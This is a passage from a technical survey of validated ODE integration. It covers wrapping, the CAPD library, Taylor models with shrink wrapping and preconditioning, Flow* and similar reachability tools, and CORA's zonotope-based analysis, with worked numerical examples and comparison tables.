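where R₀ is the original box of starting states, which the solver never refits. C accumulates the derivative matrices of all steps so far, and Q·R holds the errors. CAPD calls this a doubleton. Szczelina and Zgliczyński (2016), in *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations*, describe how to keep C free of intervals: the solver picks one ordinary matrix from the interval product and moves the difference into the error part. A starting set 0.1 wide and accumulated errors of 10⁻¹² then no longer have to share one box.

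### Where the turning frame still loses

All these sets have flat faces, but nonlinear systems bend them. A pendulum swings more slowly at larger amplitudes, so a set of starting states shears into a crescent, and a parallelepiped has to cover the whole crescent. In the mean value form, the excess comes from S, whose entries widen with the set. If the second derivatives of f are around 1, a set of width w picks up an excess of roughly w² per unit of time. This is a millionth for w = 0.001, which hardly matters, but a quarter for w = 0.5. Taylor models avoid much of this excess by storing curved sets, although they need techniques such as shrink wrapping and preconditioning to control their error part.

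The user can also lose accuracy before the first step by enclosing the starting set too loosely. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020), in *CAPD::DynSys*, start a pendulum from a line segment, with position between 2 and 3 and velocity equal to 5 minus the position. After two time units, the position range is 0.52 wide if the set is stored as a segment in a tilted frame, but 7.3 wide if it is stored as the upright square around the segment. Some of the extra width comes from real trajectories, because the square contains starting states that the segment doesn't.

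Neumaier proposed a harder test with two variables, in which nearly every orbit is periodic but some pass close to an unstable equilibrium. Errors near the equilibrium grow like e^(1.5t), and the set becomes long, thin and bent. At Neumaier's request, Lohner ran AWA from a point 2⁻⁸ away from the equilibrium, and the enclosure stayed accurate to 0.01 for about twenty periods. From 2⁻¹⁶ away, it lasted about one period. On a stable linear system, AWA kept the enclosure's width at 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ up to t = 1000.

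### How fast solutions can separate

The logarithmic norm bounds the true divergence. For a square matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ - 1)/h as h → 0 from above,

where I is the identity and ‖·‖ measures the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Take A to be the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Then I + hA describes how a small difference between two solutions changes in a short time h, and μ(A) is the greatest relative rate at which that difference can grow. If μ(A) never exceeds a number m on a convex full enclosure of two solutions x and y, then

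‖x(t) - y(t)‖ ≤ e^(mt)·‖x(0) - y(0)‖.

Unlike an ordinary norm, μ can be negative. For x' = -x, μ = -1 and the bound shows that solutions converge, whereas a bound using the Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow them to separate like e^t.

The result depends on how one measures length. For the oscillator, Euclidean length gives μ = 0, so distances never grow. Measuring a vector by its largest component, as an upright box does, gives μ = 1, and the bound then allows growth by a factor of e^(2π) per revolution. This is exactly the growth that wrapping produces, and it comes entirely from measuring a rotation with a box.

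The Lorenz system shows what true divergence does. Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection has three equations:

x' = 10(y - x), y' = x(28 - z) - y, z' = xy - (8/3)z.

Its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny differences grow along a typical trajectory, is about 0.9. An initial width of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 10⁻¹⁰·e^(0.9t), which reaches 1 at

t = ln(10¹⁰)/0.9 = 23.03/0.9 ≈ 25.6.

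The attractor, the set on which trajectories settle, is about 40 wide in the x direction, and the enclosure would cover that range by t ≈ 30. No method can keep the enclosure narrower on a typical trajectory, because the true solutions are that far apart by then. Each extra correct digit in the starting state extends the useful time by only 2.6.

A solver that relied on the logarithmic norm alone would do much worse. For single steps from around the point (15, 15, 36), Zhang and Yap computed logarithmic norms between 2.1 and 3.3. At a constant 3.3, the width would reach 1 at t = 7. At a constant 14, the value at the origin, it would reach 1 at t = 1.6. The logarithmic norm bounds growth by the worst direction at every moment, but a real difference between two solutions turns and spends much of its time in directions where it grows slowly or shrinks. Zhang and Yap therefore intersect this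 bound with the one from the mean value form. In their one-step tests, this more than halved the area of some full enclosures for the Van der Pol oscillator but gave almost no improvement for the Lorenz system.

### CAPD

CAPD (Computer Assisted Proofs in Dynamics) is a free C++ library from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Marian Mrozek began it in the early 1990s for a proof of chaos in the Lorenz system. According to Kapela and colleagues, the first integrator used logarithmic norms and was slower and less efficient than the current one. Lohner's method replaced it around 2000. Other programs now use the library, including dReal, a solver for logical formulas that contain differential equations.

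CAPD's main set representations are the doubleton and the tripleton. A tripleton encloses the accumulated errors in both a parallelepiped and a box in a QR frame, and uses their intersection. The QR box still bounds the set if the parallelepiped becomes nearly singular, and the parallelepiped cuts off the box's corners when the box fits a slanted set badly. The user can choose Taylor or Hermite–Obreschkoff steps, and either ordinary or higher precision.

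CAPD also encloses the derivatives of the solution with respect to the starting state. These form a matrix V that satisfies V' = Df(x)·V, where Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f and V starts as the identity. For n variables, CAPD's algorithm takes on the order of n³ operations, whereas adding these n² equations to the original n and running an ordinary validated solver would take on the order of n⁶. Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2007), in *C^r-Lohner algorithm*, extend the idea to derivatives of any order r and control wrapping separately for the state and for the derivatives.

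With the derivatives, a short computation can prove statements about all future time. To find a periodic orbit, the program looks for a zero of F(x) = P(x) - x, where P is the map that follows a trajectory once around. It applies Newton's method to a whole box of candidates, using enclosures of F and its derivatives. If the result lies inside the box, the box contains exactly one zero. Higher derivatives can show that some orbits are stable. Using derivatives up to order five, Wilczak and Zgliczyński proved that invariant tori surround certain periodic orbits in two systems, one of them a periodically forced pendulum. Both systems are three-dimensional, so a trajectory that starts inside such a torus can never leave it.

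The Poincaré map P takes each point of a chosen surface, called the section, to the point where its trajectory next crosses that surface. Different points of a set cross at different times, so the solver has to enclose the whole range of crossing times and the states within it. The choice of coordinates affects the width of the result here too. One step in a proof of chaos in the Lorenz system requires a certain coordinate to stay below 3.6 in absolute value after two returns. When Kapela and colleagues computed the returns first and changed coordinates afterwards, they obtained [-4.16, -0.13], which is too wide to prove the bound. Doing both in one operation gave [-3.18, -1.19], which proves it.

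CAPD also handles differential inclusions, in which the rate of change may take any value in a given set at each moment, so they can describe disturbances or control inputs that vary in an unknown way. Treating such an input as an unknown constant can underestimate its effect. A constant force of size ε moves an oscillator at rest by at most 2ε, but a force of the same size that reverses with each half swing adds 4ε to the amplitude each cycle, without limit.

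### Theorems proved with enclosures

Proofs about chaotic systems are possible even though, as the Lorenz calculation shows, no enclosure stays useful for long. They use enclosures of many small sets over a short time, usually one or two returns to a section, and derive the long-term conclusion from topology.

The Rössler system, another chaotic model with three variables, shows how this works. Kapela and colleagues take the section x = 0 and a thin rectangle W in it, with y between -10.7 and -2.7 and z between 0.028 and 0.034. Their program cuts W into 150 pieces, encloses each piece's next return to the section, and verifies that all 150 enclosures lie inside W. Every trajectory that starts in W therefore keeps returning to W, and W contains an attractor. The program takes less than a second on a laptop.

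The proof of chaos uses two separate strips, M and N, within W. Enclosures show that after two returns the image of each strip stretches across both strips. So for any endless sequence of Ms and Ns, such as MMNMNN…, some trajectory visits the strips in that order, one at every second return. A further check on the derivatives shows that the chaotic set survives small changes to the equations. Although the conclusion covers infinitely many trajectories for all time, the computer only has to verify a finite list of inequalities, which takes less than two seconds.

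Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists also encloses returns to a section. *A counterexample to the pointwise validity of an asymptotic mean value property* (2026) calls the proof a celebrated example of such methods. The proof settled the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's list for the twenty-first century. Trajectories that pass close to the origin can take arbitrarily long to return, so Tucker replaced integration there with a change of coordinates that makes the flow almost linear. Fabian Immler later repeated the numerical part with a formally verified solver.

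The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a partial differential equation that describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. Its travelling waves obey the Michelson system, which has three variables and a parameter c. Arai, Kokubu and Pilarczyk, in *Recent Development in Rigorous Computational Methods in Dynamical Systems*, describe a proof, using CAPD's methods, that infinitely many bifurcations (qualitative changes in the motion) accumulate at a value of c between 1.26623233706 and 1.26623233708. For the full equation, Kapela and colleagues cite a proof of chaos in the same sense as for the Rössler system.

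| System | Variables | Statement proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 3 | A strange attractor exists | Tucker |
| Rössler | 3 | An attractor exists and contains chaotic motion | Kapela and colleagues |
| Michelson | 3 | Infinitely many bifurcations accumulate at one parameter value | Arai and colleagues |
| Bodies under gravity that chase each other along one curve | up to 80 | Periodic orbits exist | Kapela and colleagues |
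| Mackey–Glass delay equation | infinitely many | Two periodic orbits exist | Szczelina and Zgliczyński |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | infinitely many | Chaotic motion exists | Kapela and colleagues |

In the Mackey–Glass equation, the rate of change depends on the state one delay earlier, so the solver has to store the solution over an interval of the past. Szczelina and Zgliczyński represent it by 193 numbers in one proof, which took 12 seconds, and 769 in the other, which took 12 minutes. Each number has its own error bounds. They were surprised that a QR frame for the errors gave no improvement over an upright box, because it had in their experience with ordinary differential equations. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) extends the method to systems with several delays and introduces a better form of the error term.

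Recent work uses CAPD within longer proofs in analysis. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) uses CAPD to enclose the solution profiles that the argument depends on, and another library for the remaining interval computations. *Asymptotic stability of the degree-one vortex in the abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs model* (2026) runs CAPD with 220 bits of precision and Taylor polynomials of degree up to 40. One step of that proof needs only two inequalities, which state that certain solution components exceed 2 at given distances from the centre.

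The 2026 counterexample that cites Tucker reduces its numerical part to one scalar equation between 0 and π/2. The equation is singular at 0, so the proof needs a separate enclosure there before it can use CAPD. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats a connecting orbit, a trajectory from one equilibrium to another, in the three-variable Shimizu–Morioka system. For partial differential equations, Kapela and colleagues announced an algorithm for first derivatives as future work in 2020, and *Rigorous C₁ integration of dissipative PDEs* now provides one.

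In most of these proofs, a mathematician has chosen the section, the coordinates and the small sets to suit the problem. Kapela and colleagues say CAPD works well when there are not too many variables, the starting set is not too big and the integration time is not very long. The size of the starting set matters a lot in their driven pendulum example. From a single starting state, the enclosure is about 10⁻¹¹ wide after 100 time units. When the starting velocity can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5, the position is uncertain by 0.23 after one time unit.

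## How do Taylor models and Flow* enclose many trajectories at once?

Unlike the flat-faced sets in CAPD, a Taylor model can follow a bent set of states, because it describes the current state by a polynomial in the starting state. It consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I, and it encloses a function g on a domain D if

g(x) - p(x) ∈ I for every x in D.

For a differential equation, g is the flow, a function of the starting state z and the time t. A single Taylor model then encloses the trajectories from a whole set of starting states, and substituting a particular z gives a narrower enclosure of the trajectory that starts there.

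Neumaier traces the idea to Oscar Lanford, who used it around 1980 for a computer-assisted proof. Starting in the 1990s, Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino of Michigan State University independently developed it as Taylor models in COSY INFINITY, a software package for accelerator physics.

### Calculating with polynomials and remainders

Take two Taylor models on the same domain, with polynomials p₁ and p₂ of degree at most n and remainders I₁ and I₂. Let B(q) be an interval that contains the range of a polynomial q on the domain. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, give these rules:

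- The sum has the polynomial p₁ + p₂ and the remainder I₁ + I₂.
- The product keeps the terms of p₁·p₂ up to degree n. If q collects the terms of higher degree, the remainder is B(q) + B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂.
- The integral over time, for t between 0 and h, integrates the terms of p up to degree n - 1. If r collects the terms of degree n, the remainder is (B(r) + I)·[0, h].

Rounding errors in the coefficients also go into the remainder.

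Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, multiply models of e^x and cos x for |x| ≤ ln 2, about 0.693:

e^x ∈ 1 + x + x²/2 + [-0.112, 0.112]

cos x ∈ 1 - x²/2 + [0, 0.010].

In the product, x²/2 and -x²/2 cancel, which eases the dependency problem. The terms -x³/2 and -x⁴/4 move into the remainder, and the product is 1 + x + [-0.338, 0.299]. (The published remainder is [-0.295, 0.485], owing to slips in two of the terms.)

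On such a wide domain, however, the Taylor model gives a poor range of [-0.032, 1.993]. Multiplying the ranges of the two functions gives the narrower [0.384, 2], and the true range is [0.384, 1.539]. For |x| ≤ 0.1, the remainder shrinks to within ±0.0008 and the Taylor model gives the tighter range. Makino and Berz proved that the remainder shrinks with the (n + 1)-th power of the domain's width. Neumaier considers Taylor models most useful for complicated functions whose inputs are uncertain by up to a few percent.

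Before substituting one Taylor model into another, a program must check that the outer model is valid on the whole range of the inner one. The model of e^x above holds only up to x = 0.693, but cos x reaches 1. A program that skipped the check would compute [2.339, 2.662] for e^(cos x) at x = 0, which does not contain the true value, e, about 2.718.

Taylor models also reduce wrapping, because only the remainder is still an upright box. On the oscillator, the state after any fixed time is a linear function of the starting state, so the polynomial's coefficients describe the rotated square and the solver never refits a box around it. If a nonlinear system bends the square, higher-degree terms describe the curved edges.

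### One validated step from many starting states

The solver first computes a polynomial by repeatedly applying the Picard operator from stage one. For x' = x², it starts from the constant curve z. The first application gives z + z²t, and the second gives z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. Each application makes the coefficient of one more power of t correct, and the solver drops the terms above its chosen degree.

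The solver then picks a candidate remainder I, applies the Picard operator to the whole model p + I, and subtracts p from the result. If the difference lies inside I, the model is valid. The proof here uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which requires this containment but, unlike Banach's theorem, does not require the operator to shrink distances. If the test fails, the solver enlarges I or shortens the step.

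*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* works through a step of x' = x² for all starts z in [1, 5/4] and times up to 1/8. The candidate is

r(z, t) = z + z²t, with remainder [-1/8, 1/8].

Let e be any error in this remainder. The operator has to integrate

(r + e)² = r² + 2re + e².

For these starts and times, r lies between 1 and 3/2. Therefore 2re lies in [-3/8, 3/8] and e² in [0, 1/64], and their sum lies in [-3/8, 25/64]. Integrating r² gives z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. After adding the starting state z and subtracting r, what remains is

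z³t² + z⁴t³/3 + t·[-3/8, 25/64].

The first two terms contribute between 0 and 0.033. The last term lies in [-3/64, 25/512], since t is at most 1/8. The sum lies in [-3/64, 21/256], about [-0.047, 0.082], which is inside the guessed remainder of [-0.125, 0.125]. The candidate is therefore valid for every starting point, and the solver can keep the narrower remainder.

For the start z = 1.1, the model gives [1.204, 1.334] at t = 1/8, and the true value is about 1.275. A box around all the end states would not show where this trajectory ended. Repeating the calculation with the new remainder narrows that remainder further, towards about [0, 0.052]. The true error of r stays between 0 and 0.037. Adding z³t² to the polynomial helps more, because a remainder of [0, 0.01] then passes the test.

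The guess can also be too small. With the original polynomial, [-0.01, 0.01] fails because it maps to about [-0.004, 0.036], although a larger guess passes. For a step of 1/2, no guess would pass, because the integral of 2re can exceed e itself. The solver then has to shorten the step, even though the solution from z = 5/4 exists until t = 0.8.

### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

At the end of a step, the set of states has the form p(z) + I, where p is a polynomial and I is the remainder interval. The naive method carries the remainder into the next step as an axis-aligned box. On a pure rotation, this remainder grows exponentially, just as an ordinary box does. In a three-variable test by Neher and colleagues, the naive method returned an interval more than 10³⁷ wide at t = 100.

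Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by slightly enlarging the polynomial part. For example, let p(x) = x + 0.1x² for x in [-1, 1], with remainder [-0.01, 0.01]. The polynomial p(1.013x) covers this set without a remainder.

Shrink wrapping can make later enclosures tighter by first enlarging the set. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a simple example. Multiplying x + [-0.1, 0.1] by itself gives the range [-0.21, 1.21], because the arithmetic treats the two remainders as unrelated. Shrink wrapping first replaces the model with 1.1x, whose square has the range [0, 1.21]. Bünger adds that nobody has fully explained why the method works as well as it does.

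The method first changes coordinates so that the linear part of p becomes the identity. In Bünger's simplest version, the solver then replaces p(x) with p(qx), where

q = 1 + r/(1 - nt).

Here n is the number of variables, r is the half-width of the remainder, and t bounds every partial derivative of the nonlinear part on the enlarged domain.

Makino and Berz had originally multiplied the values instead, using q·p(x). Bünger shows that their theorem is false. In his first counterexample, p has the components x₁ and x₂ + 0.24x₁² - 0.99 on the square [-1, 1]². The original formula gives q = 2, but the doubled set doesn't even contain the old one. Where the first coordinate is 1, the upper edge of the set falls from 0.25 to 0.14, because doubling moves the points of a curved edge sideways as well as outwards. Another counterexample shows that the theorem can fail even when the nonlinear part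 is very small, though the violation is then barely visible. The integrator COSY-VI and Ingo Eble's solver RIOT both used the original version.

The corrected version still has to invert the linear part, so, like the parallelepiped method, it fails when the matrix becomes nearly singular. Neumaier also notes that after the first use of shrink wrapping, the polynomial still describes the set of states but no longer describes how each state depends on its starting state.

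Preconditioning avoids both problems. It represents the set as one Taylor model inserted into another. The inner model maps the original starting states to coordinates between -1 and 1, and the outer model maps these coordinates to the current states. The solver integrates only the outer model, because a trajectory's current state determines its future.

After each step, the solver redistributes the terms between the outer and inner models. In the QR version, it factorizes the linear part of the outer model, as Lohner's method does, and keeps only the centre and the orthogonal matrix Q in the outer model. It moves everything else, including the nonlinear terms and the remainder, into the inner model. The solver then rescales the coordinates so that the inner model's range again fits between -1 and 1. Without this rescaling, substituting the inner model into the outer one could be invalid,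 as the substitution was for e^(cos x).

Neher and colleagues show that, with preconditioning, the remainder on linear systems evolves exactly as in Lohner's method. Preconditioning takes several steps to improve on the naive method. After two steps of their nonlinear test problem, the preconditioned remainder of one variable was nearly three times as wide as the naive one.

Makino and Berz also use two alternatives to Q. Curvilinear coordinates have a first axis that points along the trajectory, and blunting increases the angles between nearly parallel columns of a matrix. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews these variants and describes their implementation in verifyode, Bünger's solver for MATLAB.

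### When Taylor models beat interval methods

Neher and colleagues compared COSY with AWA, Lohner's program. Their nonlinear test was u' = v, v' = u², with u starting within 0.05 of 1 and v within 0.05 of -1. Both programs used polynomials of order 18 and a QR frame. The enclosures were similar at first, but AWA's began to grow rapidly shortly before t = 2.8, and the program could not continue past t = 3.75. COSY was still producing useful enclosures at t = 6. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to COSY's curved sets.

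Linear systems map parallelepipeds to parallelepipeds, so curved sets bring no advantage. The comparison used three linear systems up to t = 100.

| Linear system | Steps, AWA with QR | Steps, COSY with QR | COSY with shrink wrapping |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Contraction | 216 | 122 | Interval wider than 10¹¹¹ |
| Rotation | 449 | 3,546 | Same bounds as QR |
| Contraction and rotation | 516 | 3,757 | Interval wider than 10¹⁰⁷ |

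The two QR methods returned the same bounds to the digits shown. COSY's many extra steps on the rotating systems may partly reflect poor settings, as the paper acknowledges. The paper concludes that Taylor models are usually better for nonlinear equations with large starting sets or long time spans. For other problems, interval methods can be just as good and are often faster.

Neumaier had been more critical in 2002. He called Berz's claim of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect" unfounded, since the polynomial does not stop the remainder from wrapping. Near the unstable equilibrium in his example, the remainder grows as fast as an upright box does. He expected shrink wrapping to help on stable orbits but to fail where a system stretches in some directions and contracts in others. He agreed that Taylor models can greatly reduce the losses from bending.

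The linear tests support Neumaier on shrink wrapping, which failed on both systems with contraction. Preconditioning resolves much of his objection, but it does so by adding the kind of wrapping control he had said was necessary. Makino and Berz don't mention him, but they argue that linear results "are often not characteristic for the behavior in nonlinear cases". Their best evidence is a simplified model of a muon cooling ring, an accelerator component that concentrates a particle beam. The model has four variables, and its damping brings the linear part closer and closer to singular. From a box of half-width 0.01, COSY with preconditioning completed ten cycles, whereas AWA completed 0.22. AWA needed a half-width of 0.0001 to complete 9.5 cycles, so covering the original box would have taken more than 100 million pieces.

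The extra computation in Taylor models hardly improves the enclosure on a short run from a small set, but it can help on a longer run. Bünger reports enclosures for the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11, taking the results for AWA and COSY-VI from Eble. After 2.75 simulated years, AWA and preconditioned COSY-VI had both enclosed the first coordinate to within about 0.00005, but AWA took 3 seconds and COSY-VI about 1,700. After 5.5 years, COSY-VI's interval was six times narrower than AWA's. AWA broke down after 7.4 years, while COSY-VI reached 23 years without trouble.

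### How Flow* builds a flowpipe

Flow* is a C++ program that uses Taylor models to check whether a system can reach an unsafe state. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Flow*, presented it in 2013. The user supplies the equations, the starting set, the time horizon and the unsafe set, together with the widest remainder allowed in a step. With a fixed polynomial degree, each step works as follows:

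1. Flow* tries the longest step the user permits and computes a Taylor model for it.
2. It applies the Picard operator and checks that the resulting remainder stays within the allowed one.
3. If the check fails, it halves the step and tries again. If the step falls below the user's minimum, it stops and suggests a smaller minimum, a wider remainder or a higher degree.
4. If the check succeeds, it stores the model over the whole step as one segment of the flowpipe. The model at the end of the step becomes the next starting set.

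Each segment encloses all the trajectories over its time step, so if no segment overlaps the unsafe set, no trajectory reaches that set before the time horizon. For hybrid systems, Flow* also computes where the segments meet a guard.

Alternatively, Flow* can keep the step fixed and adapt the degree. It raises the degree by one for the variables whose remainders are too wide, and then for the others if that isn't enough. Once the remainders are narrow enough, it lowers the degrees to find the smallest that suffice. Different variables can have different degrees, so a clock variable can have degree 1 while a fast-changing variable has degree 5. The 2013 version could not adapt the step and the degree together.

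On all eleven hybrid test problems, adapting the degree was faster than adapting the step. One navigation problem took 138 seconds with both fixed, 57 with adaptive steps and 32 with adaptive degrees. The runs with adaptive degrees also used a longer fixed step than the runs with both fixed, so the adaptive degrees may not explain the whole gain.

Chen and colleagues also compared Flow* with VNODE-LP on ten continuous problems. VNODE-LP often failed on the full starting sets, so they cut each set into pieces and searched by hand for the largest piece size that worked. The table shows six of the problems with running times from 2013.

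| Problem | Variables | Time horizon | Flow*, seconds | VNODE-LP, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brusselator (chemical oscillator) | 2 | 10 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Rössler | 3 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Six-variable system | 6 | 2 | 213 | Over 3,600 |
| Phosphorelay (cell signalling) | 7 | 2 | 882 | Failed |
| Genetic oscillator | 9 | 0.1 | 121 | 318 |

Flow* needed no subdivision, and its advantage is clearest with six or more variables, where the number of pieces multiplies. When both programs finished, the final widths were similar, though VNODE-LP's was narrower for Rössler, at 1.95 against 2.60. The authors caution that such comparisons are tricky, partly because Flow* used a coarse method to turn its curved sets into boxes. Neumaier cites a proof that estimating a polynomial's range over a box, even only to second order in the box's width, is NP-hard, so no known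 method solves all cases efficiently.

The polynomials also become large. A polynomial of degree d in n variables can have (n + d)!/(n!·d!) coefficients. For 30 state variables plus time and degree 4, this is 52,360 for each component of the state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan later reduced the computation with a decomposition method, which splits the equations into small groups and treats the variables of the other groups as unknown inputs that vary within an assumed range. The result holds as long as the flowpipe stays within that range. With three variables per group, each polynomial has at most 70 coefficients. The method does not track how variables in different groups depend on each other, so it suits systems whose groups interact weakly.

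### COSY, Ariadne, JuliaReach and TERA

COSY can reduce the number of coefficients it stores by expanding the solution to order 17 in time but only order 3 in the starting state. According to Makino and Berz, this takes 1,248 stored numbers for ten variables, compared with 396 in AWA, and 6,578 for twenty variables, compared with 756.

Ariadne, a C++ library for hybrid systems, offers several integrators. One of them combines the Picard test with preconditioned Taylor models. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* prints its first step for the Van der Pol oscillator,

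x' = y, y' = (1 - x²)y - x,

with x starting in [1.25, 1.55] and y in [2.35, 2.45]. The step is about 0.02 long, and the outer model's remainders are within ±10⁻⁸, although the starting box is 0.3 wide. Almost all of the uncertainty is therefore in the polynomials, which contain terms such as z₁²z₂ in the normalized starting coordinates z₁ and z₂.

JuliaReach, written in Julia, computes its polynomials by automatic differentiation, using coefficients that are themselves polynomials in the starting state. It then uses a Picard test for the remainder. It also offers other set representations, including zonotopes. On two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, JuliaReach took 211 steps, Flow* took 350, and Ariadne took 1,427. Ariadne also stored roughly eight to ten times as much data per step as the other two. Ariadne's more conservative approach was worthwhile in this case, because a proof checker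 accepted its steps and rejected those of JuliaReach and Flow*. On a stiff chemical reaction, JuliaReach took more steps than Ariadne, 33,431 compared with 10,001.

The newest of these tools is TERA, which Iraky and Sogokon (2026) built in Python on the free computer algebra system SageMath to let researchers try out new methods quickly without a commercial program such as MATLAB. TERA follows Flow*'s construction for continuous and hybrid systems, uses Bünger's corrected shrink wrapping, and relies on the MPFR library for correct rounding. It enclosed a biochemical network with seven variables from a small starting box up to t = 20 in 13 seconds, and can also handle a quadrotor model with twelve variables.

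TERA also handles continuous systems with random noise. It computes a flowpipe for the equations without noise and widens it by a bound on how far the noise can push the state. The trajectory then stays inside the enclosure with a guaranteed probability, which is at least 99.9% for a damped spring with random forcing. In a test, the enclosure contained all 2,000 simulated paths. This is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence of how tight it is, because only about two paths would be expected to leave even if the probability were exactly 99.9%.

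## How does CORA enclose systems with disturbances and neural-network controllers?

A flowpipe for a real machine has to cover unpredictable influences such as wind gusts and sensor errors, and the machine's controller may be a trained neural network. CORA (Continuous Reachability Analyzer), a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, handles both by replacing the nonlinear system with a linear one plus a disturbance. It stores most sets as zonotopes, which suit systems of this form.

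### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators. It contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βᵢ between -1 and 1.

The parallelepipeds in Lohner's method are zonotopes with one generator per dimension. With more generators, a zonotope can have more faces.

Suppose a cart's position is between 0.8 and 1.2 and its velocity is between 1.8 and 2.2. This set of states has centre (1, 2) and generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The cart coasts for half a second, which takes (x, v) to (x + 0.5v, v). Applying this linear map to the centre and each generator gives the centre (2, 2) and the generators (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.2). These describe the new set, a parallelogram, exactly.

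A push then changes the velocity by up to 0.1 in either direction. The new set is the Minkowski sum of the previous set and the set of possible pushes, which contains every sum of a point from each. For zonotopes, the program adds the centres and joins the lists of generators, so here it only appends (0, 0.1). The result is again exact, a hexagon with an area of 0.28. The smallest upright box around it has an area of 0.36.

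In n dimensions, the linear map takes about n² multiplications per generator, and the sum takes almost no work. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners but only ten generators. This efficiency let Althoff, Stursberg and Buss enclose linear systems with up to 100 variables within a few seconds in their 2007 paper, *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*.

To enclose the trajectories over a time step, CORA starts with the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step. Both sets are zonotopes, but their convex hull generally is not, so CORA encloses it in a slightly larger zonotope. It then enlarges this zonotope to cover the curvature of the trajectories and the effect of the disturbances.

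Each step appends generators, so the program has to shorten the list from time to time. This is called order reduction, where the order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. A common method replaces the shortest generators with a box. For example, the generators (0.02, 0.01), (-0.01, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01) fit inside a box with generators (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.04). This causes wrapping again, but only in the smallest parts of the set.

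### Conservative linearization

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, extend the method to nonlinear equations. Let z combine the state and the inputs. Around a chosen point z*, each component of f satisfies

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*)·(z - z*) + ½(z - z*)ᵀHᵢ(ξ)(z - z*).

Here ∇fᵢ contains the first derivatives, Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives, and ξ is an unknown point between z and z*. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. The program bounds it by interval arithmetic and adds the bound to the linear system as a disturbance. The solutions of the enlarged linear system then include every solution of the nonlinear one.

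The remainder depends on which states occur during the step, and those states depend on the remainder. Each step therefore tests an assumption:

1. The program linearizes near the expected middle of the step, at c + (h/2)·f(c), where c is the centre of the current set.
2. It encloses the linear system over the whole step without the remainder.
3. It assumes a bound on the remainder and enlarges the enclosure accordingly.
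4. It computes the remainder over the enlarged set. If the result is within the assumed bound, the step is valid and the program continues with the computed bound. If not, it splits the starting set and tries again.

This works for the same reason as enclosing the solution in a box. Under the assumed bound, the state can't reach a point where the bound would fail.

Take x' = x² with starting states between 0.9 and 1.1 and h = 0.1. The linearization point is 1.05, and

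x² = 1.1025 + 2.1(x - 1.05) + (x - 1.05)².

Without the last term, the states stay within [0.9, 1.2344] during the step and end in [0.9876, 1.2344]. Suppose the last term is at most 0.05 in absolute value. It then moves the state by less than 0.006, so the states stay within [0.894, 1.240]. All of these states are within 0.19 of 1.05, so the last term is at most 0.0361 and the assumption holds. With this smaller bound, the enclosure at the end of the step is [0.9836, 1.2384], about 3% wider than the true range of [0.9890, 1.2360].

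If the starting states range from 0.7 to 1.3, the remainder can reach about 0.19 and the test fails. The two halves of that interval also fail, but the four quarters pass. In several dimensions, the number of pieces can multiply. The pieces of a zonotope also overlap, because splitting the generator g gives two zonotopes, with centres c - g/2 and c + g/2, that both contain the original zonotope without g. Splitting therefore works less well on a set of high order.

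Althoff and colleagues tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, where it took 76 seconds. After one cycle the enclosure lay inside the starting set, so the enclosure computed for that cycle also covers all later ones. They warn that the program may get stuck on chaotic systems.

### Polynomial zonotopes and automatic tuning

Zonotopes are convex, but nonlinear systems can bend convex sets into nonconvex ones. For example, the points (α, α² + 0.1β), with α and β between -1 and 1, form a strip of area 0.4 along a parabola. Any convex set that contains this strip has an area of at least 1.73.

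A polynomial zonotope describes the strip exactly because its generators can be multiplied by powers and products of the factors. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) takes its definition of the set from *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019). Under this definition, a polynomial zonotope has a polynomial part, whose generators share factors such as α, and an ordinary zonotope with a separate factor for each generator. It resembles a Taylor model whose remainder is a zonotope instead of a box.

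The image of a polynomial zonotope under a polynomial map is exactly another polynomial zonotope. CORA can therefore keep the quadratic term of the expansion in the set and treat only the third-order remainder as a disturbance. This adds terms to the set's representation, so CORA must again reduce their number.

Users of such tools have to choose many settings, including the step size and the zonotope order, but CORA can adapt its settings during the run. It used this method on three versions of the stiff Robertson chemical reaction in the nonlinear category of an annual friendly competition between verification tools (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The runs took 151, 239 and 310 seconds. The largest rate constant was 10,000 times larger in the third version than in the first, but CORA needed only 57% more steps. The developers still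 set one precision parameter by hand for each version.

### Disturbances that vary over time

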